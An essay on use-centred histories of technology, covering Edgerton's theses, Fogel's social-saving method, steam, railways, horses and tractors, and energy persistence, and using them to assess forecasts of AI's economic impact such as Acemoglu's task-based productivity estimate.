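# Use-centred histories of technology as a check on forecasts of AI transformation

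## Studying technology by use instead of invention, and what AI forecasts claim

Use-centred history of technology studies what people used, how much of it, for how long and in place of what. Innovation-centred accounts instead date a technology's importance from its invention or first use, which places flight in 1903, nuclear power in 1945 and the internet in 1965. Most forecasts, including most of those about artificial intelligence (AI), are also innovation-centred, because they start with a new device and predict how it will change society. Historical work on the use of technologies such as bicycles, coal and frying pans is therefore of some help in judging AI forecasts.

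Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, in both relative and absolute terms, although textbooks place the steam engine around 1800. Britain burned more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s, and the world burned more in 2000 than in 1950 or 1900. In *The Shock of the Old*, a global history of twentieth-century technology, Edgerton (2006) uses figures like these to argue that technologies typically reach their heaviest use decades after they are invented.

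The book opens with a news story about NASA's unmanned X-43A, which in March 2004 flew for ten seconds at about seven times the speed of sound. A newspaper treated the flight as the latest step in a century of steady advance. The aircraft that carried the X-43A aloft was a 1950s B-52 bomber that had also served the X-15 programme, whose pilots reached Mach 6.7 in the 1960s. The X-43A's engine was a variant of the ramjet, which had already powered a British missile designed in the 1950s.

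### The case against equating technology with innovation

David Edgerton, a historian at King's College London, set out the programme some years before the book, in *De l'innovation aux usages. Dix thèses éclectiques sur l'histoire des techniques* (1998), which put ten theses to his fellow historians. English and Spanish versions followed, *From innovation to use* (1999) and *De la innovación al uso* (2002). He complains that historians, especially English-speaking ones, write about innovation and believe they are writing about technology. Wiebe Bijker's well-known study, for instance, follows the bicycle to 1890, the plastic Bakelite to 1920 and the fluorescent tube to 1945. The world has made more bicycles than cars every year since the late 1960s, so a history that stops in 1890 leaves out nearly all the bicycles ever ridden.

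Edgerton insists that the point is not original. He cites the historian George Clark, who wrote in 1937 that adoption and use are what count in economic history, and the economists Paul Stoneman and Paul David, who in 1986 tied productivity to how fast and how widely firms apply new technologies rather than how fast inventors develop them. He also notes that English has special words for novelty (invention, innovation) and for growing use (adoption, diffusion), but none for use itself or for its decline.

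Studying the use of technology instead of innovation changes which periods, places and people matter. A new technique adds most to economic growth while it is spreading fastest, which is usually long after the innovation. A few countries produce most innovations, but nearly every country imports most of the techniques it uses, so there is little reason to expect a country's inventiveness to determine its growth. Edgerton argues that if it did, the advanced economies should have diverged over the past 150 years, but on the whole they have converged. He grants that the United States, which pulled far ahead in the middle of the twentieth century, is an extremely important exception, and that innovation may have had a good deal to do with its lead. A history of use also includes a wider range of people, since inventors were overwhelmingly male, white and well-off and most users are not.

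Two of the theses concern technological determinism, the idea that a society's techniques shape the society. Edgerton thinks this idea deserves more respect than historians give it. He calls the usual version, in which *innovations* shape society, absurd. Few innovations ever reach large-scale use, and use determines a technique's effect. Even the version he respects is incomplete, since it takes the extent of use as given. A forecast that goes straight from the release of an AI model to a changed economy is incomplete for the same reason.

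Wide use does not prove that a technology is important either. Offices everywhere rely on staplers and paper-clips, but nobody thinks bureaucracy would collapse without them, because there are many other ways to hold paper together. A technology's importance depends on how much better it is than the best alternative. Robert Fogel used this comparison to find that railways added less than 5 per cent to American output in 1890. People easily forget alternatives. In the mid-1980s Edgerton asked engineering students what could replace satellites for long-distance communication, and they could think of nothing, even as companies were laying fibre-optic cable around the world.

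The last thesis treats futurism as a historical subject. Enthusiasts promised that the railway, the steamship, radio, the aeroplane and the internet would bring peace by drawing peoples together. Others promised that the ironclad, Nobel's explosives, the bomber and the atomic bomb would bring peace because they were too terrible to use. The promise hardly changes from one device to the next, and people believe it each time only if they forget the previous one. Edgerton quotes an explanation from Paul David, who suggested that industrial democracies may find it useful to look to the future because the prospect of shared abundance lets them put off fights over who owns what now.

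Edgerton describes the theses as an attempt to make "tacit rules of thumb" explicit, and that description is fair. Historians can use them to decide where to look, but none of them establishes that new technologies always spread slowly or change little. That conclusion would need evidence from particular cases.

### Six terms and a frying pan

People arguing about AI often confuse one stage of a technology's life with another because the words for the stages sound alike. Teflon is a convenient example for telling the stages apart, and *The Shock of the Old* gives the dates.

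*Invention* is the creation of a new idea or method. The DuPont company invented the plastic PTFE in 1938. *Innovation* is the first practical use of an invention, or its first product: the wartime bomb programme used PTFE, and DuPont named it Teflon and first sold it in 1945. Then the cycle began again with a new object. Marc Grégoire invented the non-stick frying pan in France in 1954, and a new company, Tefal, launched it in 1956. (Popular legend gives the credit to the American space programme, which came along much too late.)

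*Deployment* means making a capability available to users, whether or not they use it. Tefal had deployed its pans once they were in the shops. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to start using a technology, such as a cook's decision to buy a pan and fry something in it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a population, including how intensively people use it. By 1961 Tefal was selling a million pans a month in the United States alone. That was fast, but it came twenty-three years after the plastic was invented.

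That leaves *intensity of use*, meaning how much an adopter uses the technology, measured in hours, say, or as a share of output. For the pan, it might be the share of a household's meals cooked in it. Sales figures don't measure this, since many of the million pans sold each month may sit unused in cupboards. Similarly, a company that adds an AI assistant to every copy of its word processor immediately deploys it to all its customers, but doesn't yet know how many of them will write with it, or how often.

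### The dispute over general-purpose technologies

Economists who expect large effects from AI often classify it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across many sectors, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The standard examples are steam power, electricity, and information and communication technology (ICT). If AI belongs with them, a forecaster can use their histories to estimate its effects.

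*The Shock of the Old* questions how the technologies on the list were chosen. Edgerton asks why it includes steam rather than the heat engine, a family that runs from the reciprocating steam engine through petrol and diesel engines to gas and steam turbines. It is also unclear what "electricity" covers. It certainly includes lighting and traction, and perhaps industrial uses. But telegraphy, telephony, radio, radar and television all depend on electricity too, and if they are included, it becomes hard to say where electricity stops and ICT begins. The list also omits many pervasive technologies, among them the lathe, the milling machine, metallurgy and synthetic organic chemistry. Edgerton suspects that the technologies on the list share high cultural visibility, and that the boosterism of earlier decades has come to be accepted as history. In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*,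 the historian Steven Shapin draws a similar lesson from the book, that a technology's hold on public attention is often inversely related to its significance.

The choice of boundary matters because a historian who defines "electricity" broadly will find a much larger effect than one who defines it narrowly, even from the same facts. AI raises the problem again, since it could be counted as a new general-purpose technology or as a late stage of ICT. Unclear boundaries do not make the category meaningless, however. An economist could accept the lathe and organic chemistry as general-purpose technologies and keep a longer list. But a longer list would weaken the claim that a *very few* technologies have driven economic history, and would make the arrival of another one somewhat less remarkable.

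Use-centred historians and economists who expect delayed gains from new technology share much of their evidence but draw different conclusions from it. In the 1970s and 1980s, growth in the rich countries slowed despite talk of a computer revolution. Some economists responded that the gains would come late, as they had with electricity. Paul David had found that electrification did most for American industrial productivity in the 1920s, not the 1880s. Edgerton cites this result with approval because it shows that the date of an innovation is a poor guide to when it has an effect. But David's argument only corrects the timing for the standard list of important technologies, while Edgerton also disputes which technologies mattered and by how much.

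Suppose that ten years of heavy AI investment barely show up in the productivity figures. An economist of diffusion can reply that the early years of a great technology look like this, while a use-centred historian will ask whether AI was ever going to be a great technology. The economist's appeal to delay can excuse any disappointment unless it comes with a date by which the gains should arrive. The historian can wrongly infer that an effect is small because nobody has measured it. *The Shock of the Old* mostly avoids this mistake, allowing that computers may have no substitute for many of their uses.

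### Edgerton's evidence to the House of Lords

Edgerton applied the method to AI on 19 December 2017, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The transcript is in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. Asked about the dominant stories concerning AI, he picked out the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that the World Economic Forum at Davos had recently made fashionable. He told the committee that the American historical sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes had announced a fourth industrial revolution in 1948, expecting it to come from atomic energy and supersonic transport. In the 1960s Barnes moved its start back to 1935 and declared that the world was going through a fifth.

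Later in the session Viscount Ridley asked for a case in which over-excitement about a technology had done real damage. Edgerton named British atomic energy and supersonic transport, and said that the country would have been better off without the advanced gas-cooled reactor and Concorde. Barnes had based his forecast of a revolution on the same two technologies, though Edgerton did not make the connection. A bad forecast can therefore do serious harm if a government believes it and spends accordingly.

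Edgerton also read the committee a passage from a speech Harold Wilson gave in 1963, the year before he became prime minister, without at first naming him. Wilson described computers with powers of "memory and of judgment far beyond the capacity of any human being". He predicted that white-collar work would change faster than engineering, because costings and wage sheets are easier to program. He also described machine tools that could make new machine tools without human help, and warned that unless people asserted control, "the machines are going to assert their control over man". Edgerton concluded that, "unless there is evidence to the contrary", one should assume that most such rhetoric is "reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago".

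The rule is a sound starting presumption. People have made these claims many times about many machines, and a listener in 1963 who discounted them would have done well. Their repetition is a reason to distrust the rhetoric, though it is not evidence about what a particular machine can do. Wilson's claim about judgment was false of the computers of 1963, but computers did later take over the wage sheets, and the presumption alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of claim. Distinguishing them depends on the exception, and Edgerton did not tell the committee what evidence would satisfy it. His own method would presumably require evidence of use, compared with the alternatives, and a demonstration of what a system can do would not be enough.

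Edgerton went further when asked about children's job prospects. He said that any single new technique will have "a small effect in relation to the total economy", and that Brexit would probably matter more than AI for employment. This claim is much bolder than the rule, and he gave less support for it. It also fits a little awkwardly with *The Shock of the Old*, where he finds it easy to imagine a productive world without cars or aeroplanes but concedes that a world without electricity is, in some respects, "a different matter". He was speaking almost five years before the release of ChatGPT, so his estimate of AI's effect was about an earlier technology. His argument about rhetoric has held up better, and people still use the book to make it. Raven (2026), in *shock therapy for the hype hustle*, concludes from it that innovation is real and technology-led futurology is nonsense.

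### Capability forecasts and impact forecasts

An exchange in the same session shows which AI forecasts this history can test. Baroness Bakewell suggested to Edgerton that driverless cars would put all taxi and lorry drivers out of work. "If we have them," he replied, and then made the case for buses, trains, walking and cycling. He did not dispute that engineers could build such cars. Lord Giddens had already reminded the witnesses that people had thought an autonomous vehicle completely impossible only a few years before.

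Giddens was talking about a capability forecast, a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do. Bakewell was making an impact forecast, a prediction of what AI will change in the economy or society. A history of horses, coal and contraceptives is almost no help in predicting whether a neural network will learn to drive, and sceptics who rely on it for that purpose are misusing it. It is very useful for understanding the steps between capability and impact: whether firms adopt a technology, how intensively they use it, what it displaces, and whether people choose something else.

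Forecasters often blur capability and impact. A month earlier, Olly Buston of the think tank Future Advocacy had told the same committee that, according to McKinsey, existing technology could automate more than 30 per cent of the tasks in 60 per cent of occupations, which is a claim about capability. His own organisation's estimate, that between 20 and 40 per cent of jobs in each parliamentary constituency were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s, is closer to a forecast of impact, though a job at high risk may not be lost. Richard Susskind, who has written on the future of the professions, did forecast impact. He thought many short-term claims for AI were greatly exaggerated, but found it hard to imagine the same level of employment in the 2030s and 2040s.

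Susskind also told the peers that the past is not much of a guide here, and the anthropologist Henrietta Moore thought it unwise to extrapolate from it. Edgerton's answer is that this sort of claim also has a long history, which people who predict a transformed future have always had to deny to be convincing. Settling the argument requires an estimate, for a particular technology, of how different the world would have been without it.

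## Measuring how much difference a technology makes

In the early 1960s, economic historians began estimating how much difference a technology had made, starting with American railways. W. W. Rostow had called railways decisive for America's take-off into sustained growth. Robert Fogel, then a graduate student, disagreed, since wide use does not prove that a technology was decisive.

Fogel needed a measure that combined how much people used railways with how much they saved by doing so. He called it the social saving.

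### Fogel's railways

The social saving is the cost of doing the same work with the best alternative, minus the cost with the technology in question:

*Social saving = (unit cost with the alternative − unit cost with the technology) × quantity*

Economists usually express the social saving as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). In *Social savings*, a review of the method, Leunig (2010) gives the example of a million people who get something for $8 instead of $10. The social saving is $2 million, or 2 per cent of GDP in an economy with a GDP of $100 million.

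The formula uses the quantity people buy after the technology arrives, so it usually overstates the benefit. Suppose that only 600,000 of the million would have paid $10. They save $2 each, or $1.2 million in total. The other 400,000 would have gone without at the old price, so they gain less than $2 each. If demand falls evenly as the price rises, they gain $1 on average, or $0.4 million in total, and the true benefit is $1.6 million. The error is larger when the price falls further. If people keep spending the same total on a good while its price drops to a tenth of what it was, the true benefit is only 26 per cent of the social saving.

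This bias suited Fogel, who wanted to show that America could have managed without railways. Because the measure exaggerated their benefit, a modest result would strengthen his argument.

Fogel's answer depended heavily on the alternative he chose. Compared with wagons alone, railways would have been worth more than a third of national income in 1890, but compared with canals, their social saving in long-distance farm trade was about 1 per cent. He even used detailed maps to work out where engineers might have dug another 5,000 miles of canal. Without counting those extra canals, he put the upper limit for all freight at 4.7 per cent of national product, leaving out passengers. According to *The Shock of the Old*, this means an America without railways would have reached its 1890 output in 1891 or 1892.

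Albert Fishlow's estimate for the same question was about double Fogel's. Leunig concludes that no such estimate is authoritative and that they are best read as rough orders of magnitude. Fishlow also found that the trunk lines accounted for only 8 per cent of the total saving, because most of their heavy traffic ran along routes where canals already worked well. The most valuable lines were those that replaced wagons.

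### Steam, and the date of the estimate

The social saving of a technology also depends on the year. Leunig reports that Nick von Tunzelmann valued all the steam engines in Britain in 1800 at about 0.2 per cent of GDP, and attributed roughly half of that to James Watt's improvements. Dan Bogart's estimate for turnpike roads in 1815 is at least 1.65 per cent, about eight times the figure for steam engines.

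*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) traces how steam's contribution to growth changed over 150 years. It uses growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker between additional capital and rising total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. The totals include both stationary engines and railways.

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker (percentage points a year) |
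|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Watt patented his engine in 1769. Crafts estimated the delay before steam's main effect at about 80 years in this working paper and about 100 in the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004). Watt's low-pressure engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to produce the same power that the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century produced with 5.

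A large saving can add very little to annual growth, as one of Crafts's calculations shows. In constant prices, a year's supply of one horsepower of steam cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

Growth accounting counts all the capital invested in steam as a contribution to growth, which overstates its effect because investors would have put at least some of that money to other uses. Crafts's figures are small even so, but they leave out spillovers, meaning benefits to other firms that the accounts don't trace back to steam. Crafts thought these were negligible before 1850 and perhaps much larger afterwards, which would make the main effect of steam bigger but no earlier.

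Some gains come much faster. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $960 to $360 between 1909 and 1916, as it introduced the production line. Leunig multiplies the price cut, $786 in 1916 money, by the 577,036 cars sold that year and gets $453 million, about 1 per cent of American GDP. Many of those buyers would not have bought a car at the 1909 price, so the true benefit was smaller. Even half that amount would be remarkable for one company's way of making one model, after only seven years.

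### The V-2 and the atomic bomb

Edgerton makes the same kind of comparison for weapons, where the alternatives were in production at the same time. The German V-2 rocket could carry one ton of explosive about 200 miles and could be used only once. A bomber could carry ten times as much over a greater range, and could be reused. Germany spent around $500 million on the V-2 and made nearly 6,000 of them. By one estimate Edgerton cites, it could have built 24,000 fighter aircraft instead. All the V-2s together had less destructive power than a single large Allied air raid on a city. At least 10,000 slave labourers died producing them, about twice as many people as the rockets killed.

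Germany probably could not have found fuel and pilots for 24,000 more fighters, so that figure is better as a measure of what the rockets cost than as a guess at how strong the Luftwaffe would have been without them.

The American atomic bomb cost just under $2 billion. After the war the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of what bombing had achieved, estimated that 220 B-29 bombers with conventional bombs could have done the same damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and 125 the same as the Nagasaki bomb. The United States had already built about 4,000 B-29s, for $3 billion. It made four atomic bombs during the war, at about $500 million each, and the existing fleet could have matched the damage from each in one raid at little extra cost. The bomb's planners had to ask the air force to reserve some cities, because conventional raids might otherwise have destroyed them first.

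Edgerton also suggests that the atomic programme may have lengthened the war by taking resources from other weapons. This is much harder to establish because historians still argue about why Japan surrendered. If one aircraft destroying a city frightened the Japanese government in a way that 220 aircraft did not, the area destroyed is the wrong thing to measure.

Edgerton himself concedes another problem with the method. The hydrogen bomb was far more destructive than the atomic bomb, and once a rocket could carry it, the combination made sense even in terms of destruction per dollar. Anyone who judged the bomb and the rocket by their first versions would have been right about 1945 and badly wrong about what came next. Economists distinguish between static efficiency, which concerns what works best now, and dynamic efficiency, or what works best over time.

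The economists Jones and Tonetti derive a more general version of this problem. A firm that replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the machine is no more expensive saves nothing on the day of the switch, because the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than workers do. In Jones and Tonetti's historical data, the difference is at least 5 percentage points a year. At that rate, a machine that matched a worker at the switch would be twice as good value as the worker after about 14 years.

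Promoters of bad technologies also promise later improvement. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, which Edgerton criticised before the House of Lords committee, had a negative social saving. One forecast put the loss compared with building pressurised water reactors at around £2 billion in 1975 prices.

### Gains that freight costs miss

Paul David objected to Fogel's railway estimate in 1969. Cheaper transport lets other industries grow, and if their costs fall as they get bigger, the economy gains more than the saving on freight. David thought the full benefit might be ten times the social saving, but he didn't name any industries where this had happened. Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears as an example. By 1897 it had a 786-page catalogue, and it needed fast, reliable delivery to sell on that scale.

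The next approach was to look at the whole network. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, which shares its title with Fogel's book, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) measured each county's "market access", roughly how cheaply it could trade with all the other counties, giving more weight to larger markets. They estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent, and that more canals or better roads would have done little to reduce the loss. This is equivalent to an annual loss of 3.2 per cent of national product, which is well within Fogel's upper limit, although the fall in land value sounds far more dramatic than his result.

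Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, reached much higher estimates by dropping the earlier studies' assumption that businesses everywhere already used the efficient amount of labour, materials and capital. Under that assumption, the last dollar spent on these inputs produces exactly a dollar's worth of output, so a little more manufacturing in a county adds nothing on balance. In census records, however, manufacturers' spending on inputs averaged only about 80 per cent of their revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg read this as a sign that market power, difficulty in borrowing and other distortions were keeping production too low. If so, an extra dollar of inputs would have produced more than a dollar of output, and anything that led factories to expand would have created a surplus. They estimate that railways increased the size of a county's manufacturing sector but did little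 to make its factories technically better.

The size of this extra loss depends on what would have happened to the population without railways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that American productivity would have been 5.5 per cent lower if the population had stayed at its actual 1890 level. They add this to Fogel's figure of 2.7 per cent for the direct loss from more expensive transport and get a total about three times his. In their other main scenario, fewer immigrants come and the population shrinks until workers are as well off as they actually were, and productivity is 26.7 per cent lower.

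Most of that larger figure is the product of three numbers. Without railways, the inputs used in an average county fall by 1.11 log points, or about two-thirds. The surplus lost is about 13 cents for each dollar of revenue. Total sales are about 1.6 times the economy's final output, because businesses also sell to each other. Multiplying 1.11 × 0.132 × 1.6 gives 0.234 log points, a fall of about 21 per cent. The remainder comes from differences between counties, as production moves away from the places where expansion was worth most.

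The 26.7 per cent loss comes from a scenario in which the United States has 66 per cent fewer people. The missing workers are no worse off, because the model assumes that their living standards stay constant. If the population were a third smaller instead, the loss would be 14 per cent. If only manufacturing had distortions, the 26.7 per cent would fall to 16.5, and with no distortions at all the effect would vanish. But even the 5.5 per cent figure is enough to overturn Fogel's claim to have found an upper limit, because the social saving isn't an upper limit if the technology also expands other activities that were too small to begin with.

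Edgerton is suspicious of secondary benefits, and describes "spin-off" as a propagandistic argument that few informed people took seriously. His suspicion is justified when the example is non-stick pans from the space programme. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's surplus is different because they specify its source and estimate its size.

### The same arithmetic for AI

Economists forecast the effect of AI with a measure closely related to the social saving. As a share of GDP, the social saving equals the rise in an industry's TFP multiplied by that industry's share of the economy. Hulten's theorem extends this to the whole economy, where the total gain is approximately the share of activity that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving in that activity.

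The best-known application is Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, built his ten-year forecast in four steps:

1. AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by the wages that employers pay for them.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those tasks, which makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
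3. In those tasks, AI cuts labour costs by about 27 per cent.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost, so the total cost saving is about 14 per cent.

Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a rise in TFP of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks this may be too high, because the experiments behind the third step used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate to about 0.53 per cent.

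A strength of the method is that it includes a comparison with the alternative. The experiments measured how much faster people worked with AI than with only their ordinary software. A forecaster who starts from the number of chatbot users has no such comparison.

The inputs to Acemoglu's estimate are weaker. He took the 23 per cent in the second step from research on computer vision, not language models, and the 27 per cent from experiments with early language models in writing and customer support. Like a valuation of steam in 1800, his estimate may therefore be accurate for the version of the technology he measured but a poor guide to later ones.

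The formula multiplies its inputs together, so moderate changes to them make a large difference to the result. Doubling the share of tasks, the share that firms adopt and the cost saving would multiply Acemoglu's total by eight, to about 5 per cent over ten years. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept his formula but read the evidence on each input differently, and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Their second estimate, by analogy with earlier technological revolutions, was 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. That result depends on which revolution is used. If they had used British steam, Crafts's table would have given them at most 0.38 points, and only after decades.

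Later estimates are mostly in the same range as Aghion and Bunel's. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* summarises projections that apply Acemoglu's framework sector by sector, with slow, medium and fast adoption. Output per worker would grow by an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries with large finance and technology sectors, such as the United States and Britain, and by an extra 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), a newer study of 65 American industries, projects TFP growth of up to 0.9 points a year. It also models the Baumol effect, in which industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of the economy and hold back its average growth.

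The highest figures come from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. *AI Economics* (2026), which compares Anthropic's work with Acemoglu's, gives the company's range as 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. The top of that range is more than twenty-five times Acemoglu's estimate, although both teams use the same accounting framework. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number, but that doesn't show which inputs are wrong. Finding out requires measuring adoption and cost savings in ordinary workplaces.

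Even with better inputs, Hulten's theorem would leave out some effects because it assumes, as Fogel did, that the economy is efficient. Hornbeck and Rotemberg report that distortions in American manufacturing were larger in 1997 than in their nineteenth-century data. If AI leads firms to expand, the theorem will miss part of the gain. Railways led firms to expand partly by bringing in more workers and materials. It is less clear that a technology firms buy to save labour will also lead them to expand.

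The formula also treats AI as a way of doing existing tasks more cheaply. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of gain to the light bulb, which raised output per hour permanently but stopped adding to growth once everyone had it. It contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, which prompted many further inventions, and the microscope, which helped scientists make discoveries. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but sets aside the most important ways AI could affect the economy, above all by speeding up research. This is a fair complaint about the scope of his conclusion, but it doesn't show that the task savings are larger than he thinks.

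New tasks and new goods cause a further problem because a forecaster has to use quantities from before the change. In the example of the $8 purchase, the forecaster would multiply the $2 saving by the 600,000 people who were already buying and get $1.2 million, when the true benefit is $1.6 million. When demand grows, a forecast therefore tends to be too low, whereas Fogel's method gives a figure that is too high.

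Estimating a technology's benefit from the use of what it replaced can miss a large share of that benefit when the technology creates a new kind of consumption. In *Time is money*, Leunig (2006) studied passenger trains in England and Wales from 1843 to 1912, counting savings in time as well as fares. By 1912 the social saving had reached 14 per cent of national income, and the benefit after allowing for the growth in demand was still 6 per cent. Trains had by then created a new good, mass travel, so multiplying the saving per trip by the number of stagecoach passengers would have left out most train travellers.

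## Why old technologies stay in use

Most new technologies coexist with older ones, often for decades. Canals, the alternative in Fogel's railway calculation, were still carrying freight in 1890. *Persistence* is the continued use of a technology after a newer one has become available for the same work, and it takes three forms. Use of the old technology may keep growing, as the world's use of coal did long after oil arrived. It may decline slowly, as the use of horses did on American farms. Or the old technology may survive on a small scale, in a niche that suits it or as a backup for the newer one.

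Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* gives examples of old technologies kept as reserves. Households with electric light kept candles and paraffin lamps, and ships with powered steering carried hand-operated gear. These reserves have become rarer in rich countries as the main systems have become more reliable. Technologies can also stay in use in niches, which can be larger than people expect. Petrol cars generally beat electric ones in the early twentieth century, but electric cars still made up about a fifth of Berlin's motor taxis between 1907 and 1918, and electric floats later delivered milk to nearly every household in Britain.

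### Wood, coal and oil

The historian of science Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* that new energy sources add to old ones instead of replacing them, contrary to the familiar story that wood gave way to coal and coal to oil. According to a passage quoted in Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026), people now fell about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year for burning, three times as much as a century ago, and burn more coal, oil and gas than ever.

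Fressoz thinks energy sources grew together because each depended on the others, as he explained to CNRS News in *The myth of energy transition* (2025). Miners held up their tunnels with wooden props, which bent under the rock and had to be replaced regularly. In the early twentieth century British mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of props a year, while a century earlier the whole country had burned about 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood a year. Oil later increased the demand for coal, because cars need steel and roads need cement, and making both uses coal. It also made wood cheaper by powering chainsaws and logging machines. The link between wood and coal weakened in the late twentieth century, as The Pensive Quill (2025) notes in a review of the book.

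Historians usually convert fuels into units of energy and plot each one's share of the total. Fressoz prefers absolute quantities because the climate responds to the total amount of carbon. These suit his purpose, but they can mislead anyone who wants to know what a new technology replaced. Coal mines used wood for pit props, which are building material, but coal did replace wood as Britain's main fuel. Fressoz also reports that the world's firewood production has doubled since 1960. Over the same period the population grew from about 3 billion to more than 8 billion, so firewood production per person fell by about a quarter.

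His own exceptions suggest that devices disappear more often than materials do. He accepts that electric light made kerosene lamps obsolete. But people went on using oil for lighting, and by the 2000s car headlights alone consumed much more of it than the entire world did in 1900. He can name only a few materials that declined, such as whale oil, asbestos and sheep's wool. The use of wool has fallen by a third since the 1950s. Predictions that AI will displace some kind of work are similarly ambiguous, because AI could end the current way of doing the work while people buy more of the result.

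None of this shows that the accumulation must continue. In *The Delusion of "No Energy Transition"*, Nafeez Ahmed praises Fressoz's data but argues that renewable energy can end the cycle of ever more extraction. Fressoz says that a real transition is possible in electricity, though he points out that electricity accounts for only 40 per cent of emissions. The Jacobin review fairly criticises the book for offering little theory. A record of quantities isn't enough to predict when an old technology will fall out of use, though economists have a rule that helps.

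### The replacement rule

An owner should keep old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running new equipment. Running costs cover labour, fuel and repairs.

Suppose an old machine costs 8 per unit to run, and a new design costs 9 per unit, including its purchase price spread over its output. A firm that already owns the old machine keeps it, because 8 is less than 9. A newcomer has to buy a machine either way, and the old design would cost it 11 per unit, 8 to run and 3 to buy, so it chooses the new design. Both firms have made the right decision, although the first is using a design that is no longer worth buying.

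The owner will switch when the new design's full cost falls below 8, or when the old machine's running cost rises above the full cost of the new one. Diewert (2013) quotes a standard account in which rising wages eventually push the labour cost of running an old machine above the value of its output, and the owner retires it. Higher wages can also make a new machine cheaper than an old one. Suppose that wages make up 6 of the old machine's 8 but only 2 of the new one's 9. If wages rise by 30 per cent, the old machine costs 9.8 and the new one 9.6, so the owner should switch even though neither machine has changed.

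Resale complicates the rule. If the owner could sell the old machine for the equivalent of 1.5 per unit, keeping it would cost 9.5 per unit, counting the forgone sale price, so selling would make sense. But the buyer would then use the machine, so one firm's decision to modernise can keep an old technology in use elsewhere, as happened with American horses.

### Horses and tractors

The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were enormous, and they could plough but not cultivate a field of growing crops. The first small, agile model, the Bull, appeared in 1913, and Henry Ford's mass-produced Fordson followed in 1917. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work between rows of crops. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) follows the change from horses and mules to tractors over fifty years.

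| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

In 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor, but tractors already supplied almost two-thirds of the pulling power. New investment had shifted even earlier, and from the mid-1920s horses accounted for only 15 to 30 per cent of the power that farmers added each year, except at the bottom of the Depression.

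Horse breeders anticipated the shift to tractors. A colt needed about three years to grow before it could do a full day's work, so breeders had to guess future demand. Olmstead and Rhode divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing one, and named the ratio "Dobbin's q" after a measure that economists use for company investment. When the ratio fell, breeding fell too. By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jackasses as ten years before. The average age of the country's horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Nearly three-quarters of farms still had horses or mules in 1935, but many of these animals had been bred before the tractor was a serious rival.

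Farmers kept their horses partly because early tractors couldn't do every job. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also had horses or mules. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017) treats this limited range of jobs as a cause of delay separate from the size of farm that could justify a tractor. Engineers removed the limits one at a time. Rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling, and a power take-off let them drive the machinery they towed. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

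Many economists thought farmers had been too slow to adopt tractors. One study of the Corn Belt found that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't. Manuelli and Seshadri disagree in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. They built a model in which farmers can rent any input, face no obstacles to switching and always choose the most profitable mix. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model closely reproduced the growth in tractor numbers from 1910 to 1960.

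They explain the timing by wages and tractor quality. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors did, so higher wages made them more expensive to use. The average quality of new tractors more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so farmers seem slow to adopt them only if one assumes that a tractor in 1920 was as good as one in 1960. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model underpredicts the number of tractors in the late 1950s by about 30 per cent, and with quality held at its 1910 level, the shortfall is severe.

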